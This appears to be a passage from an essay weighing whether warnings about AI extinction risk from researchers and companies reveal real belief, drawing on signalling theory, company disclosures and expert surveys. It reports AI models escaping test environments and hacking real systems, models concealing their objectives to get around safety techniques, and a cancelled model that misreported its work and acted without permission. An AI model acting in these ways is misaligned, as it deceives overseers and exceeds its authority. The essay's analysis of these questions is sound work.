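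Silence, meanwhile, becomes more informative. A silent researcher has a 9 per cent chance of being engaged at first, when many engaged researchers are quiet, but only a 3 per cent chance later, when just one of them is. If colleagues notice this, they may treat silence as a sign of not caring, which pressures the remaining quiet people to speak up and makes speaking up even less informative. They may also misjudge someone who has studied the arguments closely, found them unconvincing and seen no need to say so.

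All 48 of the less engaged researchers who speak out in the example may sincerely believe that AI could be catastrophic, perhaps because colleagues they trust think so. They need not be trying to impress anyone either. Spence points out that students acquiring an education need not think of themselves as signalling. The 19 engaged speakers may be as sincere and well informed as the 12 were before, but they can no longer show it by speaking out.

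### Pessimism as a virtue to display

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, described one way a signal of concern can stop being informative. While arguing about whether to campaign for a pause in AI development, he mentioned that some people who worried about AI hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem. Since the money made no real difference to OpenAI, Ngo suspected they were thinking about what the purchase would signal.

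Ngo cited climate activists who refuse to fly as an example of people sliding into virtue signalling. Another participant objected that the environmentalists he knew who didn't fly rarely mentioned it, and were trying to help a little and live with integrity. Ngo replied that showing integrity was a nicer name for virtue signalling. He admired it as a display of unselfishness, but said that groups trying to do good often choose a virtue somewhat connected to good results, then "signal the hell out of it" until the connection is gone. In his view, this had already happened with pessimism in AI safety, and accelerationists were doing the same with optimism.

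Pessimism could follow this pattern. When few people had heard the arguments for AI risk, those with a bleak view had probably read a good deal about it. If their colleagues came to admire bleakness, even well-read people would have had a reason to sound gloomier than their evidence warranted. This differs from the example of the 100 researchers, where more people came to make the same statement. In Ngo's account, the same people may push the virtue further than it deserves. Among accelerationists, who see worry as timid, someone who has never considered the risks has as much reason to sound cheerful as someone who has considered them and found them small.

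Ngo made the claim about pessimism in passing and gave only a few anecdotes as evidence. He also disclosed that he worked for the company whose product people were refusing to buy. His example doesn't quite fit the complaint, because going without a useful tool is a real sacrifice and therefore better evidence of conviction than a gloomy remark. But Ngo also objected that people in AI safety need to use the best models to understand them. If he is right, refusing to pay could be an honest sign of commitment and still make the work worse. Similarly, the able workers in Spence's example spend money on education that makes them no more productive.

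### Grandstanding

In *Moral Grandstanding*, Tosi and Warmke (2016) argue that people grandstand when they say something in public moral debate largely so that others will think them morally respectable. This desire must be strong enough that they would be disappointed if nobody came to think better of them. Grandstanders may still believe everything they say and want to help the cause.

One common form of grandstanding is piling on, in which people repeat what others have said to show that they are on the right side. Another is ramping up. Tosi and Warmke imagine Ann saying that a senator should face public censure. Biff replies that anyone who really cared about justice would want the senator removed from office. Cal mentions a long record of fighting for social justice and proposes criminal charges. Nobody has produced any new facts about the senator. Tosi and Warmke explain the escalation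 by social comparison. Biff may have thought of himself as more principled than most people, and once Ann has spoken, he has to go further than she did to keep that position.

P(doom) would be easy to ramp up, since a person can raise it without doing anything else. Say a party guest who thinks of herself as unusually worried would normally give a figure of 30 per cent. If two others say 40, she might say 60, and her figure then depends partly on what the other guests said. Tosi and Warmke are mainly concerned with moral reputation, but they note that people can also grandstand about their intellect. A high estimate might be meant to show that the speaker has understood something others have missed.

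They expect grandstanding to make listeners cynical. People who notice the motive begin to suspect that moral talk is mostly for show, and then discount sincere speakers too. The discount may be too large, because psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how self-serving others are. *Virtue Discounting* provides some experimental support for this kind of discount. It reports that people credit someone with less virtue for a good deed when others could see it. This is a problem for anyone trying to set an example, since others have to see the example to follow it. Participants did think better of someone if they thought the public act was meant to promote a norm, and worse if they thought it was meant to gain a reputation.

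The larger claims about what grandstanding does to public debate are mostly predictions. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, a 2019 paper that Tosi and Warmke wrote with several colleagues, says that there was virtually no empirical research on virtue signalling as a distinct psychological phenomenon. Grandstanding is also hard to identify because it depends on motives that other people can't see. *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* therefore suggests that people should mostly respond to the content of a moral claim and stop guessing at its motive. This is good advice for people who can assess the arguments about AI themselves, but those who can't, and who rely on knowing that informed people are worried, still have to judge the speakers.

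### Evidence from people who want to look good

The philosopher Neil Levy defends virtue signalling, arguing that it can give listeners evidence even when the speaker offers no argument. Fanciullo and Hill, in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, set out his reasoning before attacking it. In one of Levy's examples, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. If several other competent people also get $43, the second friend should lose confidence in her answer, although nobody has shown her a mistake. Levy thinks that people who pile on in a moral debate provide the same kind of evidence by showing how many share a judgement. They also show how confident they are, like a stranger who gives directions to the station without hesitating.

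Fanciullo and Hill reply that the extra diners count only because each works out the bill separately. If they all use the same broken calculator, counting each of them means counting the same evidence several times. Suppose each independent endorsement doubles the odds that a claim is true. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024, but if nine people copied the first, all ten together only double the odds.

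Some people who signed the Statement on AI Risk may have relied on the judgement of famous signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If so, their signatures would add little evidence about AI beyond Hinton's and Bengio's. Signatures from people who had worked through the question themselves would add more, but the list doesn't show which ones those are.

Fanciullo and Hill also argue that everything useful in virtue signalling comes from expressing commitment to a norm, which people can do without wanting recognition. The wish for recognition adds a motive unrelated to the truth. Levy accepts that the signals are reliable evidence only if they are mostly honest. But listeners usually can't tell which speakers are honest, so when showing off is widespread, they have to give everyone's testimony less weight, including that of people who only want to help.

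Westra's *Virtue signaling and moral progress* defends the practice on different grounds. Many customs survive because people think others follow them and would disapprove of anyone who didn't, so arguments against a custom may not change much even if everybody accepts them. British gentlemen went on duelling long after the moral and legal case against it was familiar. One wrote a will the night before the duel that killed him, asking God to pardon the step he felt custom forced him to take.

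For such a custom to change, people need to learn that their peers' attitudes have changed, and Westra thinks virtue signallers help spread the news. Sincere campaigners propose a new standard, people who want to look good repeat it, and a wider public concludes that it had better conform. His example is flight-shaming, the campaign to embarrass frequent flyers. It coincided with a drop in air travel in several countries, though that doesn't prove it caused the drop. AI researchers' custom of not mentioning extinction seems to have been open to the same kind of change. Even someone who joined the warnings mainly to look thoughtful would have shown colleagues that the subject was no longer off limits.

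Fanciullo and Hill accept that the desire for recognition may speed up moral progress, but point out that it can speed up change for the worse in the same way. People move towards whatever their own group admires, and the group may be wrong. The desire to look good would spread careless optimism among accelerationists as readily as worry in the AI safety community.

Westra thinks reputation also limits the damage. People despise hypocrites, and when companies posted support for Black Lives Matter in 2020, strangers replied with evidence of the companies' own racist conduct. Speakers also want to seem reasonable, so exaggeration can backfire. These checks look weaker for a stated probability of doom. Stating one doesn't commit the speaker to any particular behaviour, so hypocrisy is hard to show. And a group that already expects disaster may not find a very high number unreasonable.

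### What a list of names can still do

Even if a public statement reveals little about each signer, it can create common knowledge, as the Center for AI Safety hoped its statement would. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Stating a fact publicly can matter even when everyone already knows it privately. Ten researchers in a laboratory might all worry about extinction, and each would bring it up at a meeting if sure that the others wouldn't laugh. Suppose the director emails each of them separately that a survey found all ten were worried. Each now knows that the others are worried, but not whether they received the same message. A colleague who didn't might still laugh, to avoid looking foolish in front of the rest. If the director reads out the result with everyone in the room, this doubt disappears. A published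 list of names can have a similar effect on a whole profession.

A hesitant researcher wants to know whether colleagues will support her, or at least not make fun of her. For that, it doesn't much matter how hard each signer has thought, because someone who signed because a friend did is unlikely to mock her for agreeing with the same sentence. Tosi and Warmke concede that grandstanders' statements can give a group something to rally around when it can't otherwise reach a consensus. In the example of the 100 researchers, about 14 spoke out at first and 67 did later. A researcher who would speak only with a majority on her side would have kept quiet in the first period and felt able to speak in the second, even though speaking out then revealed far less about who was engaged.

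A list of signatures, though, only makes it common knowledge that these people were willing to sign. If many of them signed to fit in, each might overestimate how worried the others were and keep acting worried for their sake, much as the duellists kept up a custom they privately condemned. Surveys that don't publish people's names are a useful check, because respondents have less reason to please their colleagues. The 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests that many experts in the field did take the danger seriously that year, as the Statement on AI Risk conveyed, even if some of the signers had thought little about it.

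## What do warnings from AI companies reveal?

People who answer an anonymous survey gain little by sounding worried, but the head of an AI company speaks in public and has a product to sell. Many critics therefore treat the industry's talk of extinction as advertising. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball rejects the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". If the critics are right, listeners can learn from an executive's warning what the executive wants to sell, but very little about what the executive believes.

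### The case that doom sells

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds credits it with a power that the company's salespeople might hesitate to claim.

Richard Seymour applied the idea to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), after the warnings of that September. He argues that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this predicts its output well. But he thinks they then treat the goal as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. In his view, this makes the product sound far more powerful than it is. The danger also becomes a reason to fund the people who describe it, on the argument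 that if conscientious developers don't build the technology, worse ones will.

Like Seymour, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, doesn't accuse the researchers of lying. His article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* responds to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so investors need to believe that it will be extraordinarily powerful. A warning that AI could wipe out civilisation, he suggests, also implies that it can handle routine office work such as email.

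This version of the charge is hard to refute, because it could be true even if the speakers are sincere. But it is a claim about the effects of warnings, so supporting it would require evidence that investors or customers pay more for AI after hearing that it may kill them. Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If warnings of doom help sell AI, the buyers they persuade are probably investors rather than households.

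The thermostat comparison doesn't settle how dangerous AI systems are, either. Johnson (2026) recounts in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their testing environments, and some hacked into real systems while trying to carry out an objective. The owners of the hacked systems had the same problem whether or not the models really had goals.

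### Who gave warnings, and when

Concern about AI risk is older than the companies that now warn about it. David Krueger entered the field because of it in 2013, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. So if Ball means that the industry made up the risk to sell chatbots, he is wrong.

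The companies may still have made use of the fear of AI. Seymour points out that it was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Altman joked in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

Other companies got rich from AI without any such warnings. Meta sold AI for years while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played down the danger. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. Nvidia's market value rose roughly eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

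This shows that a company didn't need to talk about doom to profit from AI. But Meta already had billions of users and a very profitable advertising business, and Nvidia could sell chips to everybody. OpenAI and Anthropic began with little more than skilled staff and a promise that their technology would matter enormously. Warnings might have helped them raise money and hire people, even if such warnings would have done nothing for Meta.

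Executives have also tended to warn less as the commercial pressure on them rose, which is odd if the warnings were making money. By November 2023 Altman was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In a 2024 essay about the coming "intelligence age", he named only one drawback, disruption to jobs. Amodei, who seems more worried, published a long essay that year about how well things could go.

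A cynical explanation of the same history is that Altman used fear to attract money and staff while OpenAI was small, then stopped once investors came anyway and regulation became the bigger threat. His earlier statements fit this explanation about as well as they fit a sincere worry that faded or that lawyers told him to keep to himself. Records of what he said in private would make it easier to tell these explanations apart.

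By 2026 the pattern had partly reversed. In September, Fortune (2026) observed that two leading companies seemed to be competing to show more concern for safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and their companies endorsed it. The summer's escapes had prompted the letter, so it can be explained without a marketing motive, although looking careful was also good for business after those escapes.

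### A warning to shareholders

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI systems developed without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risk factors, the things that could hurt an investment in its shares. SpaceX, a rival in AI, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them.

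Risk factors therefore fill about 28 per cent of Anthropic's prospectus and at most 15 per cent of SpaceX's. But Anthropic's 93 pages cover more than extinction. The company also warned that it might lose key staff, run short of computing power, meet opposition to data centres or lose one of the few customers that bring in much of its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the list also includes a fight with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. A long list may mean that a company faces many dangers, or only that its lawyers are cautious.

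US securities law gives companies good reason to warn investors about risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue a company if its prospectus misstated an important fact or left out one that the company had to disclose. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Mentioning a danger that never materialises costs a company very little compared with the billions it could lose by leaving out one that does. If the shares later fall, the company can also say that it warned investors.

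Anthropic had a further reason to mention existential risk. Amodei had publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and other employees had also talked about the danger. After a disaster short of extinction, a shareholder could have sued, quoting these statements and asking why the prospectus didn't mention the danger. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted the passage included even if its executives had privately dismissed the risk.

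Suppose a company would include such a passage 99% of the time if its executives believed their own warnings, and 90% of the time if they had said the same things without believing them. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so the passage should barely change anyone's view of whether the executives are sincere. It mostly repeats what they had already said in public.

The passage still created risks for Anthropic. If an Anthropic model harmed someone, that person's lawyers could use the passage to argue that the company had foreseen the danger. Regulators and campaigners can also quote it. It invites the obvious retort, which is the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, and a company interested only in sales would presumably prefer to avoid that.

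Some of the more technical admissions are better evidence than the line about existential risk. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they were. It added that the models were doing a growing share of its research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Investors could sue if a statement about what Anthropic's models already do were false, whereas nobody could disprove the hedged claim that AI *could* pose an existential risk. Admitting these problems also gives business customers a reason to hesitate.

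Anthropic presented its listing as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, and Ortutay writes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. Investors bought $81 billion worth of shares in November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The warnings evidently didn't deter them. It is harder to say whether the warnings attracted them, because investors could also see how the business was doing, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if the prospectus had contained milder warnings.

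### What Anthropic gave up

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its words, and Anthropic announced what may be several on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

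The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that Amodei sees this wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

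Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened and closed 15.9 per cent up. The rise may instead have been due to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. But if investors reward a company for looking careful, a company that didn't care about extinction would have as much reason to announce a delay as one that did.

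The delay probably won't give the world much more time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) presents a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. If the company kept up the 14-day wait for the whole period in which AI takes over AI development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

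These numbers are estimates of the public's gain, not Anthropic's loss. A company can lose a lot of sales by releasing a model six weeks late without making anyone much safer. The two are connected, though, because a company that keeps improving its methods during the delay loses less of its lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

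The staff moves look like the bigger sacrifice, because skilled researchers are scarce and every month they spend on monitoring is a month they aren't improving the product. These moves are hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic's warnings are only words. But they don't show that its executives fear extinction in particular, since a company afraid of thieves, lawsuits or new laws would also want better security. Voters angry about AI had just helped elect a Democratic majority in Congress, and the party's House leader had promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

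Amodei had already given a longer list of sacrifices in October, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei named nine decisions he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but let only a small group of cyber defence partners use them until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei thought this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. He also said that Anthropic's biology safeguards were so strict that biologists joked about them and rivals used them as a selling point against the company.

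Giving up a lead of that size is hard to explain if warnings are purely a way to make money. But Amodei chose the examples himself, and a list of costly decisions leaves out any times the company took the profitable option. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders may not notice.

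Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer case of a company putting a principle ahead of its business. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Few companies would start such a dispute for publicity. But the principle concerned what governments may do with AI, and someone could hold it just as firmly while thinking that human extinction from AI was science fiction.

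### OpenAI's cancelled model

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model had narrowly missed its safety standard, as Ray (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

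OpenAI dropped a more capable model within weeks of its launch because of its safety tests, which suggests that the tests aren't only for show. The decision is much weaker evidence about whether anyone at OpenAI expects a catastrophe, because a company worried about either extinction or its customers would have had reason to cancel the model. An assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and businesses that relied on it might leave or sue. These faults are also mild versions of what alignment researchers fear from much stronger systems. OpenAI continued to build stronger models and said it would work on the safety of future ones, which it expected to be more capable still.

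Better evidence would be a decision that made sense only if the company took catastrophe seriously. For example, a company with a popular, well-behaved model might still refuse to train its successor because it didn't know how to control anything stronger. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but it hasn't had to keep that promise.

But continuing to build AI doesn't prove that a company's warnings are insincere. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, worked through an example. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic alone stopped and a rival took its place, the chance of disaster would double from 20 to 40 per cent. So a frightened person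 could carry on in good faith. But the argument depends on how much better than its rivals a company thinks it is, and every company in the race can flatter itself about that.

### Safety-washing

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. Safety-washing doesn't require a false statement. Anthropic could truthfully announce a six-week delay and still be safety-washing if it let people believe the delay had removed most of the danger.

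Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. The pause would then be an ordinary gap between runs. Others replied that an employee would expose such a trick, and that Anthropic wouldn't sacrifice so much trust for so little gain.

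These replies make it less likely that the delay was faked, but they do less to rule out exaggeration, since an employee who found the delay real but unimpressive would have nothing to expose. To judge that, an outsider would need to know whether a training run had been ready to start in November and what the company did with the chips instead. Anthropic has embedded outside evaluators, including METR, and given them access like that of employees, so someone who holds no shares in the company may be able to find out.

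People sometimes make the accusation of safety-washing too freely. A researcher who thinks the arguments about extinction are weak may work on stopping a medical system from misdiagnosing patients, and can fairly say that this makes AI safer. The employer is safety-washing if it cites that work as proof that it has the risk of extinction under control.

A display of safety can also do good whatever the motive behind it, because competitors may copy good safeguards, even if only to attract recruits. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and its competitors feel pressure to match them. When recruits join because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this.

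Mowshowitz likes this but sees how it could go wrong. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may name a safety practice because they expect Anthropic to like the answer. Other companies then get a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits. His larger objection is that by staying at the front, Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better standards. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

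### Executives as the faces of AI safety

Some people in the AI safety community complain that Altman and Amodei have become the public faces of their cause and are discrediting it. Listeners who might believe a warning from an independent scientist distrust it when it comes from someone raising billions of dollars to build the technology, particularly if that person doesn't call for the work to stop. The suspicion then spreads to people with no commercial interest in AI. Someone who brings up extinction with friends can come across as another tech enthusiast repeating the companies' hype, and some journalists already see colleagues who take the risk seriously that way.

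Others in the community reply that a person can believe in the danger without calling for a ban, since there are many positions between shutting everything down and cheering the companies on. That is true, but it doesn't help much with an audience that has heard the warning mostly from executives. It is also unclear how much harm the executives do, because the complaint rests on people's impressions of conversations. The executives' fame has probably brought the subject to many people who would never have heard of it from an academic.

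The simplest remedy is to give little weight to what executives say about extinction and listen to people who don't profit from AI. The two groups were becoming easier to tell apart by late 2026. Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023. In November 2026, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition that the center had organised declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Serazio counts Coxon's warnings as part of the industry's sales pitch, intentional or not. They may have that effect, but a wish to sell Anthropic's products doesn't explain well why someone would quit the company and then join a protest against it.

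## Do researchers who say they are concerned know the arguments?

People who distrust warnings from AI executives can listen to researchers instead. Many researchers have signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and thousands have answered surveys on the subject. But a researcher who only repeats colleagues' views adds little to them, so it matters how many have examined the arguments themselves. The available surveys suggest that many concerned researchers don't know the arguments, although those who know them best tend to be the most worried.

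### A survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts what they knew about AI safety and what they thought of it. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of ERA, a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship.

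Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from the safety literature, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, before and after reading a short passage. Field based the statements on objections that researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make trains run on time will both do better if they stay switched on, get more computing power and stop anyone from changing their goals. Both therefore have a reason to resist a shutdown, even if they don't hate people or value survival for its own sake. Much of the case for existential risk depends on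 this idea, because it explains how a harmless-sounding goal could make a very capable system dangerous.

About 77 per cent of the respondents (78 in Field's abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract understates familiarity with the term by reporting that only 21 per cent had heard of it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 40 per cent of the sample endorsed concern while knowing almost nothing about one of the main arguments for it, though some may have known the argument by another name.

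The name may be part of the problem. In the same survey, 43 per cent were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples, though many of them presumably do this in their work. And 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Some of them had evidently met that idea, or worked it out, without learning its name.

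Respondents could also agree with Field's statement about catastrophic risks while worrying very little. In the same survey, 43 per cent said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since a danger can deserve attention and still get too much of it. Not everyone had the same catastrophe in mind, either. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was evil corporations using AI unethically rather than evil AI destroying humanity.

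### Familiarity and concern

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety literature. Among those who knew instrumental convergence better, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Of the respondents who knew that term, 15 per cent believed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

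This counts against the view that worry about AI is only a fashion. If researchers had simply picked up the worry from colleagues, the worried ones should know no more about the arguments than anyone else.

The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and as many as ten of them may have been safety researchers, who firmly rejected the idea that we can just turn AI off. Field may mainly have measured the difference between people who work on safety and people who don't.

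It is also unclear whether the reading or the worry came first. A researcher who finds AI frightening has more reason to read about it, and one who joins the AI safety community will pick up its vocabulary along with its concerns. Similarly, people who can explain what Mercury in retrograde means are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but not because the evidence for it is good. Field's respondents were also answering a confidential questionnaire, so the survey measured whether they were worried but not whether they had said so in public.

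Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. If so, reading the arguments should change sceptics' minds. Respondents each read one of four passages, such as a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the reading had made a difference. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 20 per passage, so Field could have missed a modest effect. Five minutes is also too short a time to master the subject.

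Some sceptics know the arguments very well. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into individual premises. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly disagreed about what will happen and about cause and effect, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy says that making AI permanently safe would require keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more.

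Guests on a popular podcast have usually had years to refine their views, so ignorance could still explain much of a typical researcher's scepticism. But a sceptic who has never heard of instrumental convergence might well agree with LeCun after reading about it.

### Why people signed

Signatures are harder to interpret than survey answers. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a course paper, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of that year's open letter why they had supported its call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

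Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another computer scientist, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

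These signatures were poor evidence of concern about existential risk, but few of the signers seem to have been following a fashion. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others hoped to get the attention of regulators or the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. In their summary for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec reported that all the interviewees thought companies were developing and deploying advanced AI too fast.

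Several signatories also understood the technical problem. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, pointed out that a system will find some way to maximise whatever objective people give it. People can't predict how it will do this, and it may do it in a way they didn't want. Barto had made this point in the last section of a textbook on reinforcement learning, so a researcher could learn a central argument for worry without any contact with the AI safety community.

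The interviews can't rule out status as a motive, because people seldom tell an interviewer that they signed something to impress their colleagues, and Struckman and Kupiec let the interviewees approve how the paper presented them. But the interviews do show that when a serious person signs for good reasons, the signature can still mislead readers about what that person believes.

People can misunderstand even a short statement they sign. Schneier signed the 22-word Statement on AI Risk, although he does not think AI threatens humanity with extinction. He had taken it to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a risk worth taking seriously but not worth panicking about. After seeing the headlines, he wrote that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". He had published a book on the dangers of internet-connected machines five years earlier, so a lack of thought about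 technological risk doesn't explain his mistake. It isn't clear how many other signatories read the statement as he did.

### How the wording changes the numbers

Surveys at least put the same question to many people, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, analysed the AI Impacts surveys, including the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They also asked everybody to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

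| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Share giving at least 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5 per cent | 38 per cent |

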